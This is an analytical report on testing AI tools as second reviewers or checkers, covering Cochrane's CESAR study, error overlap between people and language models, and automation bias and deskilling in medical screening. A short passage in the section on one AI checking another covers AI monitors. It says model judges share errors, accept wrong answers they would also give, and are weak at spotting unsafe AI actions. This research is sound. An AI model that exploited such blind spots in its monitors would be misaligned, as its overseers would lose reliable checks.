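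In title-and-abstract screening, Llama and Gemini each found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies in every review, and Qwen found between 77% and 89%. These ranges come from small numbers of eligible studies. Gemini's lowest result, for example, was 19 of 21. In full-text screening, Llama found at least 93%, Gemini at least 83% and Qwen at least 67%.

Looareesuwan and colleagues put the studies that a model had missed in the first step back into the second, because they wanted to test each step separately, as an aid to a second reviewer. A team that relied on one model for both steps would lose studies at both. If the model kept 90% of the eligible studies it screened at each step, the review would end up with 81% of all eligible studies.

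In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), two people and GPT-5 each screened 251 full papers for three orthopaedic reviews, and a more senior reviewer settled all disagreements. GPT-5 did well, finding 37 of the 39 eligible studies (9 of 9, 14 of 15 and 14 of 15 in the three reviews). That is about 95%, with an interval from about 83% to 99%.

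The two people disagreed with each other on seven papers, and GPT-5 matched the senior reviewer's decision on all seven. On another seven, both people agreed and GPT-5 disagreed. GPT-5 was right on four of these, including one eligible study that both people had excluded. Two people with a perfect arbitrator would have found 38 of the 39 eligible studies, and adding GPT-5 would have brought in the last one.

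This is good evidence that a third reviewer can be useful, but it has two gaps. GPT-5 had also done the title-and-abstract screening that produced the 251 papers, so any eligible study it missed at that stage had already been excluded. The senior reviewer judged only the 14 disputed papers. The decisions on the other 237, where both people and GPT-5 agreed, were counted as correct without a check.

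Adding a reviewer is also different from removing one. Vivekanantha and colleagues could use the same data to test whether GPT-5 could replace a reviewer by leaving out each person in turn and reporting what GPT-5 and the other person found together. They could then compare each of these pairs with the two people, using the same arbitrator.

### Data extraction with a person checking

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of data extraction inside six reviews that were under way at the time. The trial compared extraction by the language model Claude, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. Adjudicators judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. The trial used three successive versions of Claude, the newest from 2024, on 9,341 pieces of data from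 63 studies.

| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method did slightly better on every measure and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. According to the preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the reference answers came from an enhanced human extraction, which is unlikely to have favoured Claude.

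The advantage is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The interval for the AI-assisted group's accuracy extends only 0.6 points either side of 91.0%, which is what the usual formula gives if all 9,341 items are independent. But there were about 148 items per study, and one confusing paper can cause several errors at once. If the correlation between items from the same study were just 0.05, the interval would extend about 1.7 points either side. The trial still gives no sign that the AI-assisted method was worse.

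However, in this trial Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. The result supports having a person check an AI system's extraction. It does not show that an AI system could check a person's extraction, or how many errors Claude would have made without a human check.

Most errors in both groups were omissions. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports the same weakness in a benchmark of language models for meta-analysis. The data the models extracted were mostly right, but they left out important information. Task-specific instructions raised sensitivity by up to 15%. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong numbers, because a checker can quickly compare a number with the paper but may have to search the whole paper to notice a missing one.

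*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* bases the claim in its title on 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and a 5.2% error rate. Like other measures of agreement, these figures don't show how many of the first extractor's errors ChatGPT-4o would have caught.

Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, announced that its software's hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers in a randomised non-inferiority trial with 5,100 data points. The rate covers invented answers but not omissions. The announcement leaves the details to a preprint and gives no non-inferiority margin or confidence interval. Without these, the claim is not evidence of non-inferiority.

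The same announcement reports a specificity on abstracts of 69% for two human reviewers and 93% for Elicit. But Sanghera and colleagues calculated 99.3% for the original Cochrane teams. The 69% and 99.3% figures probably come from very different sets of records, and the announcement's comparison may be a poor guide to specificity in a full search.

Independent tests of newer models are still small. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on only eight studies from one earlier review.

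### CESAR: testing tools in live reviews

Cochrane is running its own study, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR). It covers 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews, according to slides of the same title by its principal investigator, Gartlehner. For both kinds of screening and for data extraction, CESAR compares people working without AI, people working with an AI tool, and the tool working alone. Each review is randomly assigned one of two tools.

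The design comes from the platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. All the tools share one protocol and one human comparison group, and the researchers can drop a tool or add another without starting again. They record how long each task takes, ask users how easy the tools are to use, and run the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the answers change. They grade errors by severity and check how the errors affect the meta-analyses.

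Cochrane chose the tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and keeps five others in reserve. It considered only tools that were already in use, had undergone some evaluation and would be affordable. Cochrane pays the developers a small amount so that it can hold them to a contract, and says that selection is not an endorsement.

Gartlehner disclosed a conflict of interest involving one of the choices. The research institute RTI International partners with Nested Knowledge and bought a share of the company in 2024. Gartlehner is associate director of a research centre that RTI runs with the University of North Carolina, according to his biography in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). He reports no personal relationship with either toolmaker and does not use their tools in his own reviews.

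The selection process offers some reassurance, because Cochrane's staff scored the submissions and its AI Methods Group ranked the nine on the shortlist. Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10 on alignment with principles for responsible AI use, the highest on the shortlist. Laser AI scored 6, below four tools that Cochrane did not choose, so other criteria must have decided its place. The conflict of interest matters more once results come in, because grading an error requires judgement. People with no link to RTI should grade the errors without knowing which tool made them.

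Cochrane aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026, and the University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner works, lists the project's end date as 30 November 2026. No results seem to be available yet. They will be exploratory and descriptive, will come from reviews chosen for convenience, and will not include a formal test of whether a tool can replace a reviewer.

In the meantime, Cochrane lets authors use AI tools if they can show that doing so won't compromise their review. That is hard to show within a single review. In the review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a pilot on 1,000 records would have contained about one of the 25 eligible studies, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

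### Why surviving CESAR does not prove non-inferiority

CESAR has two thresholds for each measure of accuracy, and a tool is out if it crosses either of them.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper 95% confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |
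| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |

The slides call the first threshold a futility boundary, the usual name for the point at which researchers give up on a treatment in a trial. They call the second a non-inferiority margin, although it works in the opposite way, because CESAR's rule for sensitivity uses the upper limit of the confidence interval instead of the lower one, so uncertainty favours the tool. The intervals below use the Wilson formula, one of several in common use.

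| Eligible studies found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result under CESAR's screening rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% | Continues |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% | Stops |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | Continues |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% | Stops |

A tool that finds 18 of 20 studies remains eligible, even though the data are compatible with it missing 30% of studies, but one that finds 180 of 200 is excluded because the larger sample shows that it is unlikely to reach 95% sensitivity. Small samples will be common in review updates. Twelve of the 23 reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used had nine or fewer eligible records in total, and the two updates of the living review on anhedonia added a total of three studies.

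The rule is a reasonable way to remove poor tools without losing good ones. With 20 eligible studies, it would stop a tool with a true sensitivity of 97% only about 2% of the time, but it would let a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% continue about 40% of the time. To show that its sensitivity is above 95%, a tool would have to find every study in a set of about 72, or be tested on a larger set if it missed any. Even then, it would only have met a fixed target, whereas non-inferiority requires a comparison with what the human reviewers found.

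The extraction thresholds have a different problem. CESAR's rule would have stopped both methods in the earlier trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, because both had a sensitivity below 90%. The usual human-only method had 86.5%, and the AI-assisted method did better at 89.4%.

For major errors, a lower rate is better, so the optimistic end of the interval is the lower limit. If CESAR applies the upper limit here too, as stated in the slides' heading, the AI-assisted method in the earlier trial would fail, with an interval from 2.2% to 2.8%, but it would pass with the lower limit. The researchers should state which limit they use before they report any results.

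### Asking users what is good enough

CESAR's sensitivity thresholds come from a survey that Cochrane ran in June 2025. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports the answers of 92 respondents. The survey was open to anyone with an interest or experience in evidence synthesis and AI. The lower threshold is the 25th percentile of the answers and the upper one is the 75th. For screening, these are 80% and 95%, so about three-quarters of respondents expected a sensitivity of at least 80%, and about a quarter expected at least 95%.

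There is a good case for surveying users to set CESAR's thresholds. Gartlehner told Cochrane in an interview that evidence reviewers have no agreed standard for "good enough", so CESAR needed another basis for them. A survey is more open than a private choice by the research team, and it makes it harder for the team to pick a threshold that a favoured tool will meet.

But someone who answers 95% may be guessing how well software performs rather than giving the lowest figure they would accept. Flemyng reports that some respondents were confused about what the questions meant by recall and precision. The 98% threshold for extraction also suggests that many people expect far more of an AI tool than human reviewers achieve. That could be a reasonable demand, but it doesn't test whether the tool can do a reviewer's job as well as a person.

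Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues asked a better question in their survey, because respondents had to weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the benefit of a faster review. Flemyng's respondents seem to care about the same thing, since they supported using AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings or conclusions. They can't tell whether that condition holds from the percentage of studies found.

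Suppose a review has nine eligible studies, a tool misses each one independently, and each missed study has a one-in-ten chance of changing the conclusion. About 4% of such reviews would reach a different conclusion if the tool's sensitivity were 95%, and about 17% would if it were 80%. Only the 4% figure is within the 10% that users in the earlier survey accepted. If each missed study had a one-in-three chance of changing the conclusion, about 14% of reviews would reach a different conclusion even with a sensitivity of 95%.

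The one-in-ten chance is invented, and a defensible threshold needs a real figure. Gartlehner describes CESAR as the first study that aims to measure how errors affect a review's conclusions. The protocol for quicker searches that he co-wrote ten years earlier had a similar aim, but CESAR may well be the first to try it with AI tools.

CESAR is too small to establish how often reviews would reach a different conclusion. Even if none of 15 reviews did, the true rate could be as high as 22%, and the rate for each tool would be even less certain. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 60 reviews for a 10% margin and 139 for a 5% margin.

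## Kinds of error and shared errors

Most missed studies leave a review's conclusions unchanged and a few overturn them, but a sensitivity figure counts every miss equally. It also doesn't show which cases were missed. If two pathways each find 80 of the same 100 cancers, they might miss the same 20 or two completely different sets of 20. Switching pathways wouldn't change which cancers a service finds in the first case, but in the second the service would miss 20 cancers it now finds and find the 20 it now misses.

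AI systems and people seem to miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that one had found on a mammogram and the other had missed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those that people missed had a median size of 21 mm. Judged by size alone, the human misses were more serious. The sample is too small to show how general this is, but a total count of missed cancers would leave out such differences. MASAI partly addressed this by breaking down interval cancers by tumour type.

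The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found seven studies of AI on screening mammograms, with 447,676 examinations in total. Five reported the software's errors as false negatives or false positives. Only one counted findings marked in the wrong place, and only one counted technical failures.

### Grading errors by severity

CESAR, Cochrane's study of AI tools in live reviews, plans to sort errors into three classes, which Gartlehner defines in his slides:

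- A major error substantially compromises the data and could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it.
- A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but does not lead to a wrong conclusion.
- An inconsequential difference most likely affects neither the interpretation nor the conclusion.

Suppose two methods each extract the same 1,000 pieces of data, with these invented results:

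| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 4 | 12 |
| Moderate errors | 46 | 18 |
| Inconsequential differences | 50 | 40 |
| All three, counted equally | 100 | 70 |
| Score if a major error counts as 2 moderate ones | 54 | 42 |
| Score if a major error counts as 10 moderate ones | 86 | 138 |

The two scores ignore inconsequential differences. Method B has fewer errors in total, but Method A is the better choice if a major error counts for more than 3.5 moderate ones. The data can't determine that weight, so the people who rely on the results should choose it in advance, as with a non-inferiority margin. Researchers should publish all three counts so others can apply a different weight.

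Major errors are also rare, which makes them hard to compare. If the 16 major errors in the table all concern different pieces of data, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 12 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

As with missed trials, the harm from a wrong number depends on how much weight its trial carries. The same error can therefore belong to different classes in different reviews, so a grader has to know how it affects the result. CESAR plans to check how errors affect both the meta-analyses and the ratings of the evidence's certainty.

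### Why subgroup results are often weak reassurance

A total can also hide harm to particular groups. Warren and colleagues compared their two pathways in 29 subgroups, defined by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, breast density and make of X-ray machine. Twenty-five of these subgroups each included fewer than 300 women with cancer.

In the worked example, the pathways disagree about 7.3% of the 723 cancers. At that rate of disagreement, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity extends about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate with 300 cancers, 5 points with 100 and 9 points with 35. A study with 100 cancers would therefore often fail to rule out a 5-point loss in sensitivity even if the pathways were equally good.

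Small groups can also cause false alarms. The AI pathway's 5.7-point loss on images from Siemens machines, for instance, is a net loss of only two cancers. Among 29 comparisons, a few differences of this size are likely to arise by chance.

The Siemens result is still worth taking seriously, because only 0.9% of the images used to train the software came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. The software had also done worse on Siemens images before arbitration. A service that uses Siemens machines should ask for a larger test before it replaces a reader with the software.

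A larger test is hard to run on a representative sample. The study included 2,347 women screened on Siemens machines. At the same cancer rate, it would have needed about 15,000 such women to reach 230 cancers, the number that gives an 80% chance of meeting a 5-point margin. Warren and colleagues suggest supplementing representative data with enriched datasets, which include extra cases from small groups. Enriched datasets work well for measuring sensitivity, which depends only on women with cancer, but they can't be used to estimate a realistic call-back rate or predictive value.

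### How often both checkers miss the same case

A second check can't help with a shared error, because neither checker flags the case. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of true cases that the two checkers miss. Let ρ be their error correlation, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Then:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce. The second is the extra overlap, or covariance, which equals the correlation times both standard deviations. Missing a case is a yes-or-no event, so its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)).

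For example, if one checker misses 20% of cases, another misses 25% and the correlation is 0.1, they both miss 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × √(0.16 × 0.1875), or 6.7%. The table compares that pair with two others, for 1,000 true cases:

| Miss rates | Error correlation | Missed by both | Found by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 40 | 320 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.5 | 120 | 160 |
| 20% and 25% | 0.1 | 67 | 315 |

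The checker who misses 25% is weaker alone, but shares far fewer misses with the first checker than a better checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's. The weaker checker is the better partner whenever that correlation is above about 0.17.

This advantage depends on arbitration. Checkers whose errors are less correlated disagree about more of the true cases, and arbitrators can then dismiss the correct flag. If they dismiss more than about a third of the disputed true cases, the pair with the weaker checker misses more than the pair with a correlation of 0.5. In London, the panels dismissed three-quarters of the interval and next-round cancers that the AI pathway had flagged.

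### Overlap between people and AI systems

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 showed bleeding in or around the brain. The on-call doctor, usually a trainee, read each scan first, and a qualified radiologist read it again within a few days.

| Checkers | Haemorrhages missed, of 176 |
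|---|---|
| On-call doctor | 24 |
| Radiologist | 8 |
| Best of three AI systems | 17 |
| Both the doctor and the radiologist | 8 |
| Both the doctor and the best AI system | 7 |

The AI system missed twice as many haemorrhages as the radiologist, but pairing the on-call doctor with either one was equally useful. The formula gives an error correlation of 0.55 between the doctor and the radiologist and 0.26 between the doctor and the AI system. One of the other AI systems found only 3 of the doctor's 24 misses, so this result is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

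The comparison has three weaknesses. The radiologist missed nothing that the doctor had found, which suggests that the second reading was not independent of the first. Järlevi and colleagues also assumed that doctors would accept every correct flag from the software and dismiss all 39 of its false alarms. The London panels show that this assumption is optimistic. Finally, the study counted a scan as clear if both people and all three AI systems had passed it, so it could not detect a haemorrhage that all five had missed.

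A Korean study of women who had already had breast cancer, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, could count more of the shared misses because many of the women also had ultrasound or other tests, which revealed cancers that the radiologists had missed on the mammogram. Of 454 cancers in the other breast, radiologists missed 211 on the mammogram and the AI system missed 183. Both missed 145, compared with about 85 if their errors had been unrelated. The correlation between their errors was 0.54. The AI system found 60% of all the cancers but only 31% of those that the radiologists had missed.

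The retinal study by Baek and colleagues shows the same tendency, since the photographs the software missed were evidently harder than average for people too. The software missed 37 photographs showing diabetic retinopathy, and the specialists' opinions corrected only 17 to 20 of these, depending on the pair of specialists. Yet a majority of the three specialists had found 97.4% of all the photographs with this disease.

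The overlap between human and AI errors can be much lower. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, a radiologist and an AI system missed only 2 of the same fractures out of 197 hip fractures.

Error correlations from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which cases each study counts as true. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of 1,000 visible cancers, with no correlation between their errors. Adding 200 cancers that are invisible on a mammogram, which both checkers miss, raises the correlation from 0 to 0.4, although neither checker is any worse. Leaving out shared misses lowers it. CADET II counted only cancers that at least one pathway had found, so its figures would give a correlation of −0.14.

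Researchers can reduce the first problem by having a panel re-examine the images, as some do with interval cancers. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, experienced radiologists re-examined the images of 729 women with cancer and identified the cancers that the two original readers should have acted on. A second check could realistically have caught only those cancers.

### Two people share errors too

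Supporters of AI checks can reply that two people with the same training also make the same mistakes, and the evidence supports them. In the Dutch comparison *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single radiologists found 63.9% of cancers on average and pairs found 68.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have found about 87%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two radiologists' misses. Some of this must be due to cancers that nobody could have seen, and a little more may be due to the pairs' consensus discussions.

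The London counts before arbitration are consistent with this. The two human readers both missed 320 of the 723 cancers, while the first reader and the software both missed 250, partly because the software flagged more women overall.

A fair study measures how much two people's errors overlap and how much a person's errors overlap with the AI system's, using the same cases. It would be unfair to judge the system against an imaginary second person whose errors are independent of the first person's. On the evidence so far, a person and a good AI system may well share fewer misses than two people do. That result doesn't extend to one AI system checking another.

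### When an AI system checks an AI system's work

A review team might have one language model extract data from papers and another check the extraction. If both were the same model and made the same errors, the check would catch none of them. Using a different model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

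Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, as a checker with the same misconception as the author would.

This measure differs from ρ, which concerns whether two models are wrong on the same question. Several studies report ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two chatbot answers was better. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared models with committees of three people on tasks such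 as spotting unsafe actions by AI systems.

| Study | Checkers compared | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models, average over pairs | 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the task |
| *SynthAVE* | Models from the same family | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | Models from different families | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Hossain and colleagues | A leading model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 |
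| Shi and colleagues | Two models | 0.60 |
| Shi and colleagues | A model and a committee of people | 0.41 |

Choosing a model from another company is not enough to make a check independent. It helped in *SynthAVE* but made little difference in Kohli's data. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

The correlation of 0.07 comes from a real case of a weaker but more independent checker. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the leading models were wrong on about 11% of pairs of answers and the small ones on about 34%. By the formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, slightly less than the 5.5% or so for two leading models. But the small model would disagree with the leading model on about 35% of pairs, compared with 11% for a second leading model, so somebody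 would have to settle about three times as many disagreements.

Adding more models to a panel doesn't eliminate shared errors. A panel of k models with an average correlation of ρ provides about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. Kohli's nine models, with a correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting provided no way to tell which one.

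Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the models. Those estimates correspond to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between people. The comparison favours people because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake made by most of them counted as correct. Kohli also drew labels at random from the pooled answers, so the estimates can't show how similar the errors of two colleagues with the same training would be.

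All these figures come from tests with many difficult or disputed items. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models often fail. The correlations in data extraction could be higher or lower, so a team that plans to have one model check another should measure them on its own papers.

### How seeing the AI's answer increases the overlap

Overlap in errors also depends on what the checker sees. Without help, the committees in Shi and colleagues' study were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model, Claude Sonnet, got wrong. When people saw up to three possible answers from a version of that model, this fell to 20.6%, while their accuracy on questions the model got right rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so it would not show the large loss of useful corrections.

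The losses could be serious. With this kind of help, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed plans for unsafe actions but rose on safe plans. The comparison was not randomised, and this kind of help improved results on some other tasks.

Asking a model to think differently from people may reduce their shared errors a little. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder also show mathematically that people who don't know how good a model is can be sure of gaining from its advice only if its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with their own, or if the model is good enough and their own judgement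 poor enough to make up for the overlap.

### What an error comparison should report

A study that proposes to replace a second check should publish four things alongside sensitivity and specificity:

- **Discordant cases.** The number of true cases that only the present pathway found and the number that only the new pathway found, after arbitration, with the same counts for false alarms.
- **Severity.** The number of discordant cases in each severity class, graded by people who don't know which pathway made the error.
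- **Subgroups.** The number of true cases in each subgroup and the difference between pathways with its interval, including for groups too small to support a conclusion.
- **Overlap of misses.** The number of true cases that both human readers missed and the number that the remaining reader and the AI system both missed, before arbitration. Researchers should explain how they looked for cases that everyone had missed, and which of these a careful reader could have found.

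This need not take much extra work. In the worked example with 723 cancers, the two pathways disagreed about 53, few enough for a panel to examine every one.

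## What can change after the trial

An error comparison describes one version of the software, one group of readers and one population. All of these can change once a screening service puts the software into routine use. Changes in the remaining human readers matter most, because the service relies on them to catch the software's mistakes.

### Readers who follow wrong advice

Automation bias can affect only people who see the AI system's output before they decide. In EDITH's replacement arm, the software reads the images after the human reader, so its output can influence only the arbitrators. In the triage arm, readers can see the software's assessment while they read, according to the ISRCTN entry.

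Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the images look. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
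|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The two columns also come from different mammograms, and part of the gap between them exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. People may follow wrong advice whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system.

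In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their eyes also stopped slightly less often on these images, which fits the idea that they searched less when the software had marked nothing.

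On 14 cases that the software had wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they did not simply copy it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers gave these false marks a quicker and more superficial look. The study is a limited guide to practice because the software was wrong on nearly half of the cases and two-thirds of the cases were cancers. Every reader also saw the cases without AI first, so the software's effect is hard to separate from that of a second look.

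Even so, a rough calculation shows why the result matters. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 cancers. By Taib and colleagues' figures, a reader would find about 7 of the other 10 without AI and about 4 with it. The reader would therefore miss about three more cancers with AI, which is about as many as a second reader adds in the lowest of the earlier estimates (3 to 7 in 100).

The software may still more than make up for them by helping the reader find some of the other 90. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, readers were more accurate overall with AI. Readers in MASAI also found more cancers with AI support. But the balance depends on how often the software misses a cancer, and that can change after the trial.

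The result may also depend on how experienced the readers are. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the software marked a false aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, and Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists were misled too. Still, most radiologists in MASAI were experienced, so a service with many inexperienced readers should not assume it will get the same result.

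Training may not stop wrong AI suggestions from impairing people's judgment. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Triage could also affect readers who ignore the software's marks, because it sorts mammograms so that some reading lists contain a much higher share of cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may shift a reader's threshold for calling a woman back without the reader noticing.

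### Detection skills after working with AI

Readers also have to work without the software when it breaks down or can't process a woman's images, and they may get worse at this. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

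In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether AI was used, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

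The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 10.5, to the nearest half point). A fall that large in a few months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the cause is uncertain because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients changed too. Later patients were younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

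The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. This is only mildly reassuring, because the interval for the difference includes a fall of nearly half. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Budzyń and two colleagues later called the work hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters. They added that trials could exaggerate AI's benefit if working with it makes the doctors in the control group worse, a risk that also applies to EDITH.

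In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
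|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial has not ruled out a loss of around 5 percentage points. The inexperienced doctors' result is harder to interpret because they had well over a year's more experience by the last phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

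Other studies suggest that doctors can learn from working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study followed only six doctors. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results reassuring.

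The evidence on deskilling is therefore mixed, and none of these studies tests mammogram readers. Replacing the second reader with AI might erode skills less than using software that marks images as a doctor looks at them, because the first reader still judges every mammogram unaided. But the service would need only about half as many human readings, so either each reader would get less practice or fewer people would keep the skill.

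van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply be redirecting their attention to other parts of the job, which is safe only if they can still cope when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular periods of work with the software switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Both would be easy for a screening service to arrange.

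### What happened to older detection software

Computer-aided detection, the older mammography software tested in CADET II, spread widely in the United States after favourable early studies, and it usually assisted a single reader there. Its early promise did not carry over into routine use.

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that change was not statistically significant.

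The results might have improved as readers got used to the software and as digital images replaced film. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues tested this by comparing about 496,000 digital mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

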